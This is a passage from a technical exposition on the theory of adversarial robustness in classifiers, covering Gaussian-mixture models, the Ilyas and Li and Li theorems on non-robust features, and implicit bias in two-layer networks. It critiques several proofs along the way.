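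Setting $p = 1$ in the Tsipras model has a similar effect. The strong coordinate then always matches the label, so the impossibility result no longer applies. But under the earlier linear loss, with the sum of squared weights fixed, the best weights are 1 on $x_0$ and 0.03 on each weak coordinate. Together the weak coordinates contribute nine times as much to the average score as $x_0$ does. The classifier is right on 99.96% of ordinary inputs and 0.4% of attacked ones, although using $x_0$ alone would give 100% accuracy on both.

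However, the result depends on the loss. The support vector machine with weights of length 1 puts all its weight on $x_0$ when $p = 1$, because that reduces its hinge loss to zero. The theorem on standard training requires $p \le 0.975$, which excludes this case.

Suggala and colleagues proved that gradient descent can miss a robust solution even when the data has no useful weak features. In their example, some coordinates are zero on all the data, so training never changes the random starting weights on them. Without an attack, the trained classifier is as accurate as possible, but an adversary who changes those unused coordinates slightly can make it wrong at least 95% of the time. This is a World 1 vulnerability, whereas in the Tsipras model the adversary reverses coordinates that carry information about the label.

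## Two Gaussian classes with unequal variances

The Tsipras model uses thousands of weak coordinates to produce a conflict between accuracy and robustness, but the earlier example with one large, noisy coordinate and one faint, clean one needed only two. Ilyas and colleagues analysed this kind of data with two Gaussian classes and an adversary limited in $\ell_2$ norm. The labels +1 and −1 are equally common, and an input with label $y$ has the distribution

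$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu, \Sigma).$$

The two classes have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same noise covariance matrix $\Sigma$, so the variances differ between directions of the input, not between classes. If the noise in different coordinates is independent, $\Sigma$ is diagonal, with the coordinate variances $\sigma_i^2$ as its diagonal entries. Rotating the input can make any covariance matrix diagonal and leaves $\ell_2$ norms unchanged, so it is enough to study the diagonal case.

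### Distance in standard deviations

The learner chooses the mean and covariance that make the data most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. With unlimited data it recovers the true $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. It then assigns each new input to the class that makes the input more probable. Up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood of an input under class $y$ is

$$\tfrac12 (x-y\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-y\mu).$$

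The value for class −1 minus the value for class +1 is $2x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so the classifier returns the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$.

The square root of $(x-y\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-y\mu)$ is the Mahalanobis distance from the input to the class mean. When $\Sigma$ is diagonal, this is the Euclidean distance after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. Suppose $\mu = (1, 0.2)$ and the variances are 1 and 0.01, so the standard deviations are 1 and 0.1. A change of 0.1 has the same $\ell_2$ length in either coordinate, but its Mahalanobis length is ten times as large in the second.

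The classifier's weight on coordinate $i$ is $\mu_i/\sigma_i^2$, which gives weights of 1 and 20. The denominator is the variance rather than the standard deviation because the weight includes two divisions by $\sigma_i$. The first puts the coordinates on a common scale, and the second comes from the best weight on the scaled coordinate, which is its signal-to-noise ratio, $\mu_i/\sigma_i$. The second coordinate has a fifth of the first one's signal but twice its signal-to-noise ratio.

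Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, give the accuracy of any linear classifier with weights $w$ on such data. For an $\ell_2$ attack of size $\varepsilon$, it is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{w^\top\mu - \varepsilon\|w\|_2}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The weights (1, 20) give 98.7% accuracy without an attack, which is the highest any classifier can reach on this distribution. An attack of size 0.285 lowers it to 37.6%. At that budget the second coordinate is a useful, non-robust feature, with a usefulness of 0.89 and a robust usefulness of −0.38.

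### The extra loss under attack

The first theorem of Ilyas and colleagues measures how much an adversary can raise the loss of the standard classifier. Instead of a fixed budget, the adversary faces a penalty that grows with the size of the change. Writing $v = x - y\mu$ for an input's deviation from its class mean, the adversary solves

$$\max_\delta \; \tfrac12 (v+\delta)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(v+\delta) - \tfrac{C}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2.$$

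With a diagonal $\Sigma$, each coordinate is a separate problem. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{v_i+\delta_i}{\sigma_i^2} = C\delta_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta_i = \frac{v_i}{C\sigma_i^2-1}.$$

This is a maximum only if $C\sigma_i^2 > 1$ for every coordinate. Otherwise the loss grows at least as fast as the penalty, and the adversary can raise it without limit.

The attack multiplies each deviation by $1 + 1/(C\sigma_i^2-1)$. Before the attack, the average of $v_i^2/\sigma_i^2$ is 1, so afterwards it is the square of that factor. Adding up the $d$ coordinates and subtracting the original total gives the theorem's formula:

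$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} - \mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^d\left(1+\frac{1}{C\sigma_i^2-1}\right)^2 - d = \operatorname{tr}\Big[\big(I+(C\Sigma-I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big] - d.$$

The paper drops the factor of ½, so this is strictly the rise in squared Mahalanobis distance, which is twice the rise in negative log-likelihood.

The paper also writes the penalty as $C\|\delta\|_2$, without the square, in both the main text and the appendix. But the proof takes its perturbation from a lemma that differentiates $\|\delta\|_2^2$, and the theorem is false without the square. The gain from a large perturbation grows with the square of its size, so it would eventually exceed any penalty proportional to the size, and the maximum would be infinite.

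The theorem also states that, for a fixed total variance, the extra loss is smallest when all the variances are equal. The paper shows that equal variances are the only point where shifting variance between coordinates has no first-order effect on the loss. This point is a minimum because each term of the sum is a convex function of its variance, so taking a little variance away from a low-variance coordinate raises the loss by more than adding it to a high-variance coordinate lowers it. With $C = 200$, variances of 1 and 0.01 give an extra loss of 3.01, nearly all of it from the second coordinate. Splitting the same total equally, 0.505 each, reduces the extra loss to 0.04.

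### An attack on likelihood

Ilyas and colleagues describe this vulnerability as a misalignment between the Mahalanobis distance of the data and the adversary's $\ell_2$ norm, which they say "corresponds precisely to the existence of *non-robust features*". But $\mu$ does not appear in the formula. If the second coordinate had the same mean in both classes, it would carry no information about the label, yet it would add exactly as much extra loss. The theorem therefore accounts for how fragile each direction is, but not for how useful it is.

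The reason is that this adversary tries to make an input improbable for its own class, not to make it look like the other class. The perturbation is proportional to $v$, so it pushes each input further from its class mean in the direction the input already deviates. About half of the inputs move away from the decision boundary and become easier to classify. The average of label times score does not change, whereas the adversary in the definition of robust usefulness always lowers it. In the example, this kind of attack with a root-mean-square size of 0.285 lowers the standard classifier's accuracy from 98.7% to 74%. An attack of the same size aimed at the wrong class lowers it to 37.6%.

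Equal variances do not make a classifier invulnerable either. If every coordinate has variance $\sigma^2$, the lowest possible error is $\Phi(-\|\mu\|_2/\sigma)$ without an attack and $\Phi(-(\|\mu\|_2-\varepsilon)/\sigma)$ under an $\ell_2$ attack, according to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020). What equal variances remove is the conflict between the two goals. In that case $\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w} = \sigma\|w\|_2$, so the accuracy of a linear classifier under attack is

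$$\Phi\left(\frac{w^\top\mu/\|w\|_2 - \varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

The attack subtracts the same $\varepsilon$ whatever the direction of $w$, so weights proportional to $\mu$ are best with or without an attack.

This argument holds only when the classes are equally common. For unequal class shares and unit variance, *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) gives the most accurate classifier as the sign of $x^\top\mu - q/2$, where $q$ is the logarithm of the ratio of class −1's share to class +1's. An $\ell_2$ attack in effect shortens the class means from length $\|\mu\|_2$ to $\|\mu\|_2-\varepsilon$, so the best classifier under attack has the same weights but a threshold further from zero.

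The argument also depends on the norm. Against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the accuracy formula subtracts $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ instead of $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. If every coordinate has the same positive class mean $m>\varepsilon$ and independent noise, the numerator for positive weights is $(m-\varepsilon)\|w\|_1$. The attack rescales the numerator of every such classifier by the same factor, so the most accurate weights are also the most robust, even if the variances differ. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) derives a condition for the most accurate and most robust classifiers to agree under a general covariance matrix, and concludes that most natural settings have a trade-off.

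### What adversarial training learns

The second theorem concerns a learner that fits the mean and covariance to attacked data. Ilyas and colleagues simplify the problem by letting the adversary choose a single matrix $M$ and change every input by $\delta = Mv$, with an average squared size of $\varepsilon^2$. The best choice has the same form as before,

$$M = (\lambda\Sigma_r - I)^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma_r$ is the covariance the learner has fitted and $\lambda$ takes the place of the penalty $C$. A larger budget corresponds to a smaller $\lambda$.

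The attack turns each deviation $v$ into $(I+M)v$, so the attacked data have covariance $(I+M)^2\Sigma$. The learner does best by fitting exactly this covariance. Combining $\Sigma_r = (I+M)^2\Sigma$ with the formula for $M$ gives a quadratic equation, whose solution is

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma + \tfrac14\Sigma^2}.$$

The fitted mean stays at $\mu$ because the attack stretches the noise symmetrically around it. Every fitted variance is at least $1/\lambda$, so no direction can appear almost free of noise.

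With $\lambda = 10$, the variances 1 and 0.01 become

$$0.5 + 0.1 + \sqrt{0.1+0.25} = 1.19, \qquad 0.005 + 0.1 + \sqrt{0.001+0.000025} = 0.137.$$

The attack multiplies deviations by 1.09 in the first coordinate and by 3.70 in the second. The weights $\mu_i/\sigma_i^2$ become $1/1.19 = 0.84$ and $0.2/0.137 = 1.46$, so the ratio of the second to the first falls from 20 to about 1.7. The attack's root-mean-square size is 0.285, the budget used above.

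| Classifier | Fitted variances | Weight on $x_2$ relative to $x_1$ | No attack | $\ell_2$ attack, 0.285 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1, 0.01 | 20 | 98.7% | 37.6% |
| Adversarial, $\lambda=100$ | 1.02, 0.026 | 7.8 | 97.8% | 59.9% |
| Adversarial, $\lambda=10$ | 1.19, 0.137 | 1.7 | 90.8% | 77.8% |
| Best linear classifier under this attack | – | 0.9 | 88.1% | 78.6% |

The last column uses the stronger attack aimed at the wrong class. The learner with $\lambda=10$ trained against the likelihood attack, but it still comes within one percentage point of the best linear classifier. So the flaw in the adversary's aim matters less for Theorem 2 than for Theorem 1, at least in this example.

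The best linear classifier gives the non-robust second coordinate a positive weight, whereas the best weight on a non-robust coordinate was zero in the earlier example with an $\ell_\infty$ adversary. An $\ell_2$ adversary has to divide its budget between the coordinates, so a small weight on $x_2$ adds more signal than vulnerability.

If $\lambda$ keeps shrinking, the $1/\lambda$ term dominates both fitted variances and the weights become proportional to $\mu$. Standard accuracy then stays at 85.1%, however strong the attack used in training. This may be true only of such simple data. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that a classifier trained against an arbitrarily strong adversary can reach perfect test accuracy on a Gaussian problem, but that this does not hold on CIFAR-10.

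### The range of the theorem

Theorem 2 holds for budgets below some positive limit. The explicit bound in the proof covers squared budgets only up to the smallest variance, which is 0.01 in the example. This includes the case $\lambda=100$, with a squared budget of 0.004, but not $\lambda=10$, with 0.081. Ilyas and colleagues say that their bound is loose, and the formula still solves the simplified problem at $\lambda=10$, where both fitted variances exceed $1/\lambda = 0.1$, the condition for the adversary's solution to be a true maximum.

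The simplification is exact only in the limit of many dimensions. An adversary with a fixed budget can move every input by the full $\varepsilon$, but the simplified adversary moves each input in proportion to its deviation from its class mean. In the example with $\lambda=10$, an input at its class mean does not move, while one two standard deviations away in the second coordinate moves by at least 0.54. In high dimensions, the length of a Gaussian vector varies little if many directions contribute comparable amounts, so nearly all inputs move by about the same distance. Two coordinates are too few for this, so the numbers in the example illustrate the formula but do not describe an adversary with a strict budget of 0.285.

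The model is also limited because its standard classifier is the most accurate one possible, and any change to the direction of the classifier's weights lowers accuracy. The model can therefore explain why making a classifier more robust reduces its accuracy, but not why training would produce a fragile classifier when an equally accurate robust one exists. It also does not describe how training proceeds, because it assumes that the learner has unlimited data and goes straight to the best fit.

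### The direction of the gradient

Tsipras and colleagues had observed that the gradients of adversarially trained networks, viewed as images, look more like meaningful objects than standard networks' gradients do. The third theorem offers an explanation based on the angle between a classifier's gradient and the line connecting the class means. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is the weight vector $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. In the example, its angle to $\mu$ is 76° after standard training and 49° after adversarial training with $\lambda=10$.

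The theorem compares the worst cases over all possible $\mu$. If $\kappa$ is the largest fitted variance divided by the smallest, the smallest possible cosine of the angle is

$$\frac{2\sqrt\kappa}{1+\kappa}.$$

Standard training gives $\kappa = 100$ and a worst-case angle of 79°. With $\lambda=10$, $\kappa$ falls to 8.7 and the worst-case angle to 53°. The theorem implies that the worst-case angle shrinks, but not that the angle shrinks for every $\mu$.

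However, the formula for $\Sigma_r$ implies that the angle never grows, for any $\mu$. Adversarial training increases small variances by a larger factor than large ones but preserves their order. This makes the factors $1/\sigma_i^2$ that multiply the coordinates of $\mu$ more equal, so the weights stay closer to the direction of $\mu$. The link to images is weaker, because a direction between two class means may not look meaningful to a person.

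### When standard training is already robust

Other work on Gaussian classes finds no gap between standard and adversarial training. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi studied linear classifiers when the number of training examples $n$ and the number of dimensions $d$ grow in proportion. Their main results assume that all the variances are equal. They proved that when $n/d$ is below a certain threshold, the training data are almost certainly robustly separable, meaning that some linear classifier labels every training example correctly even under attack.

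In this case gradient descent drives the loss towards zero and the weights grow without limit, but their direction converges to the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the closest training example as far as possible on the correct side of the boundary. For weights of length 1, an $\ell_2$ attack reduces every example's margin by exactly $\varepsilon$, so the direction with the largest margin is the same before and after the attack. Standard and adversarial training therefore converge to the same classifier, and, as the theory predicts, its standard accuracy does not depend on the $\varepsilon$ used in training.

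The agreement holds only for $\ell_2$ attacks on separable data. With $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ attacks, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy on separable data. On non-separable data, adversarial training with $\ell_2$ attacks raised standard accuracy, while with $\ell_\infty$ attacks accuracy first rose and then fell as the attack budget grew. Limited data gives an inaccurate estimate of the direction of $\mu$, and the term $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ in the adversarial loss can help by penalising large weights.

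Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, studied data with far more dimensions than training examples and independent, identically distributed noise in each coordinate. A share $\eta$ of the labels may be wrong, and the classifier fits every label, including the wrong ones. They proved that the classifier's error can come close to $\eta$, with or without an attack, if the length of $\mu$ grows faster than $d^{1/4}$ and the budget is moderate. In simulations with 50 training examples and 10% wrong labels, the error fell steadily towards 10% as $d$ grew when $\|\mu\|_2$ was $d^{0.3}$ or $d^{0.4}$. When $\|\mu\|_2$ was $d^{0.2}$, the error fell at first and then rose.

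Their theorems are about adversarial training, but under $\ell_2$ attacks standard training eventually converges to the same maximum-margin direction, so the conclusion extends to it. Convergence may take very many steps. Chen and colleagues' bound on the distance from the final direction shrinks like $\log n/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. Their attack budgets are also small compared with the class separation. In 200 dimensions, a mean of length $d^{0.3}$ is 4.9 from zero, while the $\ell_2$ attack in the simulations that varied $d$ had a size of 0.1.

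Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, take these results as a sign that Gaussian mixtures are too simple. They argue that standard training can achieve robustness in such settings by maximising the $\ell_2$ margin, whereas real networks trained this way are fragile. The objection is fair for the models they cite, but it doesn't apply to all Gaussian mixtures. With unlimited data from the two-coordinate example, ordinary logistic regression also learns weights in the ratio 1 to 20, so the classifier's fragility doesn't come from fitting a covariance matrix.

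The difference comes from both the unequal variances and having enough data for the classes to overlap in the training set. If the variances are equal, the most accurate direction is also the most robust to $\ell_2$ attacks, even with unlimited data. If they are unequal but the training set is separable, standard training approaches the maximum-margin direction. For example, if the training set has only one example per class, each exactly at its class mean, the maximum-margin weights are proportional to (1, 0.2). Their accuracy is 85.1% without an attack and 77.3% under an attack of size 0.285. This learner is robust because it cannot estimate from two examples how little the second coordinate varies.

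Deep networks usually fit their training sets perfectly, which looks more like the separable case, yet standard training leaves them fragile. The margin argument does not apply to them directly, because it relies on the fact that the length of a linear classifier's weight vector is exactly the classifier's sensitivity to $\ell_2$ changes in its input. In a network with several layers, small weights do not guarantee a large margin in the input space.

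## When gradient descent learns dense weak features before sparse strong ones

A two-layer network can often fit the same training data with many different weights, and gradient descent may arrive at fragile ones because they grow fastest. Li and Li proved a result of this kind for images made of patches, in which one pattern is strong but appears in few patches and another is weak but appears in many. The two patterns are equally accurate, and either could label almost every image correctly, whereas in the Tsipras model the weak coordinates together predict the label better than the strong one.

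### Strong patches and weak patches

Each image $X$ consists of $P$ patches, and each patch $x_p$ is a vector with $d$ coordinates. Each class $j$ has a strong vector $u_j$ and a weak vector $v_j$. Li and Li call these vectors features, so in this model a feature is a direction in patch space instead of a function. All the vectors have length 1 and lie along different coordinate axes. In an image with label $y$, every patch has one of two forms:

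$$x_p = \alpha_p u_y + \xi_p \quad\text{(strong)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad x_p = \beta_p v_y + \xi_p \quad\text{(weak)},$$

where $\xi_p$ is Gaussian noise. The model makes two assumptions about the sizes $\alpha_p$ and $\beta_p$:

- **Strength:** every $\alpha_p$ is much larger than every $\beta_p$.
- **Density:** for some exponent $\tau$, the sum of $\alpha_p^\tau$ over the strong patches is much smaller than the sum of $\beta_p^\tau$ over the weak ones. The proofs take $\tau \ge 3$.

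A strong patch represents something like a cat's ear, and a weak patch represents a texture that people would mistake for noise. The weak signal vector has about the same length as the noise vector in its patch.

The adversary can change every coordinate of every patch by up to $\varepsilon$, which is about the size of the weak signal and much smaller than the strong one. It can therefore erase the weak signal but only slightly reduce the strong one. Images from different classes are much further apart than $\varepsilon$, consistent with the distances Yang and colleagues measured in real datasets.

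The network has $m$ neurons for each class and applies each neuron to every patch. Its output for class $i$ is

$$F_i(X) = \sum_{r=1}^m \sum_{p=1}^P \phi\big(w_{i,r}^\top x_p\big),$$

and it predicts the class with the largest output. The activation $\phi$ is a smoothed ReLU. It is zero for negative inputs, equals $z^3/(3\varrho^2)$ for $z$ between 0 and a small threshold $\varrho$, and equals $z - \tfrac23\varrho$ above the threshold.

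### Growth by cubes

Training starts from small random weights, so at first the responses lie in the cubic or the flat part of the activation. Let $A$ and $B$ be the components of a neuron's weights along its own class's strong and weak vectors, and suppose both start positive. A strong patch produces a response proportional to $(\alpha A)^3$, and the slope of this response with respect to $A$ is proportional to $\alpha^3A^2$. Adding up the patches gives

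$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^2\sum_{\text{strong}}\alpha_p^3, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = c\,B^2\sum_{\text{weak}}\beta_p^3.$$

The factor $c$ is the same in both equations and shrinks as the network fits the data.

Suppose an image has one strong patch of size 5 and a thousand weak patches of size 1. The strong patch contributes $5^3 = 125$ and the weak patches contribute 1,000. While $c$ is constant, the solutions are

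$$A(t) = \frac{A_0}{1-125\,c A_0 t}, \qquad B(t) = \frac{B_0}{1-1000\,c B_0 t}.$$

If both components start at the same value, $B$ grows without limit as $t$ approaches $1/(1000\,cB_0)$, and by then $A$ has grown by only 14%. In the network, $B$ leaves the cubic range before this point, but it is already much larger than $A$.

This outcome depends on the exponent. With a fifth power, the strong patch would contribute 3,125 and its component would grow faster. The outcome also depends on the starting values, since a strong component that started more than eight times as high as the weak one would be learned first. Li and Li rule this out by giving each class many neurons, so that the largest starting values along the two vectors are almost equal.

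Li and Li's first main theorem, Theorem 4.3, concerns standard training when $d$ is large. After a number of steps polynomial in $d$, the network correctly labels all the training images and almost all new images. It also correctly labels almost all new images when zeros replace their strong vectors. They call the share of these modified images that the network labels correctly the feature learning accuracy for weak vectors.

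But under attack, the network fails on almost every new image. The attack replaces the weak signal $\beta_p v_y$ in each weak patch with $\varepsilon v_{y'}$, where $y'$ is another class chosen at random. The adversary doesn't need to know the network's weights, so the same perturbation fools any network trained in this way, which is one possible explanation of why adversarial examples transfer.

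The proof divides training into three phases:

1. In the cubic range, the largest weak component reaches the threshold while the strong components stay close to their starting size, which is about $1/\sqrt d$.
2. In the linear range, the weak component grows steadily. With learning rate $\eta$, the correct class's output reaches $\log d$ after about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps. A strong component would need about $\sqrt d/\eta$ steps just to grow by a constant factor.
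3. The network now fits the data, so $c$ becomes very small. Each further increase of $\log d$ in the output takes about $d$ times as many steps as the last, and the strong components never catch up in polynomial time.

### How the attack reverses the outcome

For adversarial training, Li and Li perturb each image with a single large gradient step that lowers the correct class's output, and then limit the change to $\varepsilon$. The size of this step depends on the network's weights, which are tiny at the start of training. Early attacks therefore barely change the image, and the weak component grows first, as in standard training.

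As $B$ grows, the attack removes more of the weak signal, and eventually all of it. A patch without that signal no longer produces a gradient that increases $B$, so $B$ stops growing. The strong signal never falls below $\alpha-\varepsilon$, so $A$ continues to grow. In the example with $\varepsilon = 1$, the attack reduces the strong signal from 5 to 4 and the weak signals from 1 to 0. The sum of cubes falls from 125 to 64 for the strong signal and from 1,000 to 0 for the weak signals.

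Adversarial training therefore gives almost perfect feature learning accuracy for the strong vectors (Theorem 4.4). Li and Li also simulated the process with one strong patch of size 2 and fifteen weak patches of size 1, so the cubed sizes sum to 8 for the strong patch and 15 for the weak ones. With standard training, the weak component dominated throughout. With adversarial training at $\varepsilon = 1.2$, the network first learned mainly the weak vectors and had perfect standard accuracy but no robust accuracy. After about 150 steps, the strong component and robust accuracy began to rise.

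### A gap in the robustness proof

Theorem 4.4 also states that the adversarially trained network withstands every perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ on almost every new image. The proof doesn't establish this, because it leaves out perturbations along the strong vectors of other classes. In the example, an adversary can add another class's strong vector, with size 1, to each of the 1,001 patches. If the network has learned every class's strong vector equally well, the wrong class's output is then proportional to about 1,001, compared with at most 5 for the correct class.

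The density assumption always causes this problem. Suppose there are $n_S$ strong patches of size $\alpha$ and $n_W$ weak ones of size $\beta$, with $\varepsilon \ge \beta$. Density with $\tau = 3$ means that $n_W\beta^3 > n_S\alpha^3$, so

$$n_W\,\varepsilon \;\ge\; n_W\,\beta \;>\; n_S\,\alpha\,\Big(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\Big)^2 \;>\; n_S\,\alpha.$$

The left side is what the adversary can add to the wrong class's total, and the right side is the correct class's total before the attack. The paper's appendix avoids this conclusion by treating the number of patches as a constant and dropping it from the wrong class's output. But density requires more than $(\alpha/\beta)^3$ weak patches for every strong one.

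A robust classifier exists for this example. It could compare only each class's largest response in any single patch, which would be at least 4 for the correct class and at most 1 for any other. The network in the theorem instead adds up its responses over all patches. Training never penalises this weakness because the training attack only lowers the correct class's output.

The simulation can't show that the final network is robust either. Two of its images from opposite classes typically differ by about 2 in the coordinate where they differ most. An adversary that can change each coordinate by up to 1.2 can turn both into the same image halfway between them, so no classifier's true robust accuracy can be much above 50%. The simulation does support the switch from weak to strong vectors, which the gap in the proof does not affect.

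### Measurements on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Real images have no known vectors $u_j$ and $v_j$ to remove, so Li and Li built substitute images by matching a reference network's internal output, as Ilyas and colleagues did for their "robust" dataset. Li and Li used a standard reference network to build the non-robust versions and an adversarially trained one to build the robust versions. They then trained new networks on the original data and tested them on both sets.

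The MNIST networks were ResNet-18s with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3. The others were larger WideResNet-34-10s with a budget of 8/255.

| Dataset and training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on non-robust versions | Accuracy on robust versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.6% | 0.0% | 88.1% | 44.6% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 99.4% | 94.4% | 39.5% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 95.7% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 61.3% |
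| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 86.3% | 45.1% | 10.9% | 67.9% |
| SVHN, standard | 96.8% | 0.2% | 73.9% | 65.4% |
| SVHN, adversarial | 92.0% | 58.6% | 35.5% | 77.0% |

Adversarial training moved both scores in the predicted direction on all three datasets. But the theory predicts that standard training leaves the strong components almost at their starting size. The standard networks classified 45% to 65% of the robust versions correctly, which doesn't fit that prediction. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the non-robust versions by 81 percentage points and raised accuracy on the robust versions by only 7. Adversarial training seems to have mainly suppressed fragile patterns in a network that had already learned many robust ones.

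The scores may also overstate the difference between the two kinds of features. A standard network supplied the non-robust versions, so another standard network is likely to recognise them whatever features the two share. The standard networks' accuracy on the robust versions may also come partly from non-robust features that re-emerged, as Crawford and colleagues found they did with the original construction.

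In a second test on CIFAR-10, Li and Li perturbed an image until a reference network's internal output resembled its output for an image of a chosen target class. They then checked whether a separately trained classifier predicted the target. With a standard reference network, these perturbations fooled a standard classifier in 54% to 80% of cases, depending on the pair of classes. With an adversarially trained reference network, the rate was 1% to 11%. (The paper's discussion quotes different figures for the second attack, which its table lists under the adversarially trained classifier.)

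Li and Li conclude that adversarial examples come mainly from non-robust features. The low rates are weak evidence for this. Small changes barely affect an adversarially trained network, so an attack through one would be weak even if the classifier relied heavily on robust features.

### The order of learning

In the patch model, standard training learns the fragile vectors first and hardly learns the robust ones. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* reports the opposite order in real networks. When robust and non-robust features pointed to different labels, a network learned the robust features first, then partly forgot them as it learned the non-robust ones. Tsilivis and Kempe's kernel features also suggest that robust features come first, since the ones that training fits first tended to be robust.

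In the patch model, a network would learn the strong vectors first if they were large enough. A single strong patch of size 11, for example, would contribute 1,331, more than the thousand weak patches combined. But every image contains both kinds of vector, so a network that had learned the strong ones would already fit all the data, and further training would probably teach it little about the weak ones. To reproduce the observed order, the model would need some images that a network cannot classify from the strong vectors alone.

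The architecture may matter as well. The same work found that networks have difficulty learning non-robust features without batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs during training. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 without normalisation had 29.2% accuracy against $\ell_2$ attacks of size 0.25, while one with batch normalisation had 9.2%. Li and Li's network has no normalisation, but in their theorem it still relies almost entirely on the weak vectors.

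### Selecting features or cleaning them

Li and Li construct data that contain both robust and non-robust vectors, which are orthogonal and appear in separate patches. Their theorems therefore explain how training selects between the two kinds of feature, but not why natural images contain both. The theorems also cover neither non-robust features that are parts of visible ones, such as the details of a dog's nose, nor the perturbations that Crawford and colleagues found to affect only one network.

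Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, describe a different change. In their account, standard training gives a neuron a large component along one useful direction and a dense mixture of small components along very many others. An ordinary image hardly activates the mixture because its contributions mostly cancel, but an adversary can perturb the image so that they add up. Adversarial training removes the mixture and keeps the main direction.

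In the patch model, by contrast, adversarial training changes which direction is the main one. The standard networks' 45% to 65% accuracy on robust versions fits purification better, because purification implies that standard training has already learned the robust directions. Both processes could also occur together. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* proposes a form of selection for networks that reconstruct their input, in which adversarial training drops a feature because every reversal of it raises the loss.

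### Images that lack a feature

*Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (Zhou and Pei, 2025) combines dense mixtures with data in which some images lack a feature. In its example, each class has two useful features. Of the images in a class, 60% contain both features, 20% contain only the first, and 20% contain only the second. A network that has learned only the first feature still fails on images that contain only the second, so learning the second always helps in standard training.

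Adversarial training may not learn the second feature. When the network begins to learn it, the weights contain a new dense mixture that the adversary can exploit, including on images that the first feature already classified well. With the constants that Zhou and Pei chose for illustration, learning the second feature raises the average training error under attack by 0.15, where error is 1 minus the probability given to the correct class. Adversarial training could then lose accuracy by failing to learn a useful feature, even one that would be robust after further training. The calculation uses chosen values and does not prove that training would proceed this way.

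The patch model also leaves out overfitting. Li and Li prove that their network never learns much of the noise in individual training images. Their theorem predicts almost perfect robust accuracy on new images, but the network they trained on CIFAR-10 reached 45.1%. A companion paper, *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023), tracks how strongly the weights align with the true feature and with each image's noise. Memorised noise can help a network fit its training set, but it doesn't help on new images because their noise is independent.

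In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) use a similar model with a cubic activation to study when this memorisation happens. In adversarial distillation, a student network trains on attacked images to match the predictions of a robust teacher. A few training images in the model contain a strong vector that the student cannot represent. If the teacher's predictions on those images are confident, the student can match them only by memorising the images' noise, which eventually outweighs the robust feature the student has learned. Matching uncertain predictions requires little memorisation.

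Lee and Chung looked for such images in real data by training 60 networks of each architecture, using ten random seeds for each of six robust training methods. All 60 of the small MobileNet-V2 networks misclassified the same 8,979 training images, while all 60 of the much larger WideResNet-34-10 networks misclassified the same 1,559. Whether a network can learn a robust feature therefore depends on the network as well as on the feature's strength, whereas Li and Li's network can represent every strong vector from the start.

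## When gradient descent averages features although a robust network exists

In the patch model, gradient descent learned a fragile network because it first picked up a weak pattern in the data. It can also learn one from data that contain only strong patterns. Many different weights usually fit the training data equally well, and researchers call the training algorithm's tendency to reach some of them rather than others implicit bias. For linear classifiers on separable data, this bias led to the maximum-margin direction, which is robust to $\ell_2$ attacks. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* that for two-layer networks it can lead to fragile solutions even though robust ones exist.

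### A hundred clusters

Their inputs have $d$ coordinates and come from $k$ equally common clusters. An input from cluster $j$ equals the cluster's centre $\mu_j$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma \le 1$ in every coordinate, and all inputs from a cluster have the same label $y_j$. Every centre has length $\sqrt d$, and the centres are nearly orthogonal. The exact condition is

$$k\Big(\max_{i\ne j}|\mu_i^\top\mu_j| + 4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d + 1\Big) \le \frac{d - 4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d + 1}{10}.$$

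Suppose $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 100$, with 50 clusters in each class and exactly orthogonal centres. Each centre has length 100, and any two are $\sqrt{2d} \approx 141$ apart. The midpoint between two centres is $\sqrt{d/2} \approx 71$ from each. If we ignore the noise, a classifier that picks the nearest centre therefore keeps the same prediction under any $\ell_2$ change smaller than about 71.

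A simpler classifier adds up all the centres, each multiplied by its label, and returns the sign of $u^\top x$, where $u = \sum_j y_j\mu_j$. At any centre, only that centre's own term contributes, so the score is $10{,}000$ times the label and its sign is always correct. But $u$ has length $\sqrt{kd} = 1{,}000$, so a change of length $10{,}000/1{,}000 = 10$ can bring the score to zero. In general, the change needed has length $\sqrt{d/k}$.

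The attack subtracts 1% of every centre in the input's own class and adds 1% of every centre in the other class. Each of these 100 changes lowers the score by 100. The attacked input is still far closer to its own centre than to any other, so the nearest-centre rule still classifies it correctly.

### Small weights favour the sum

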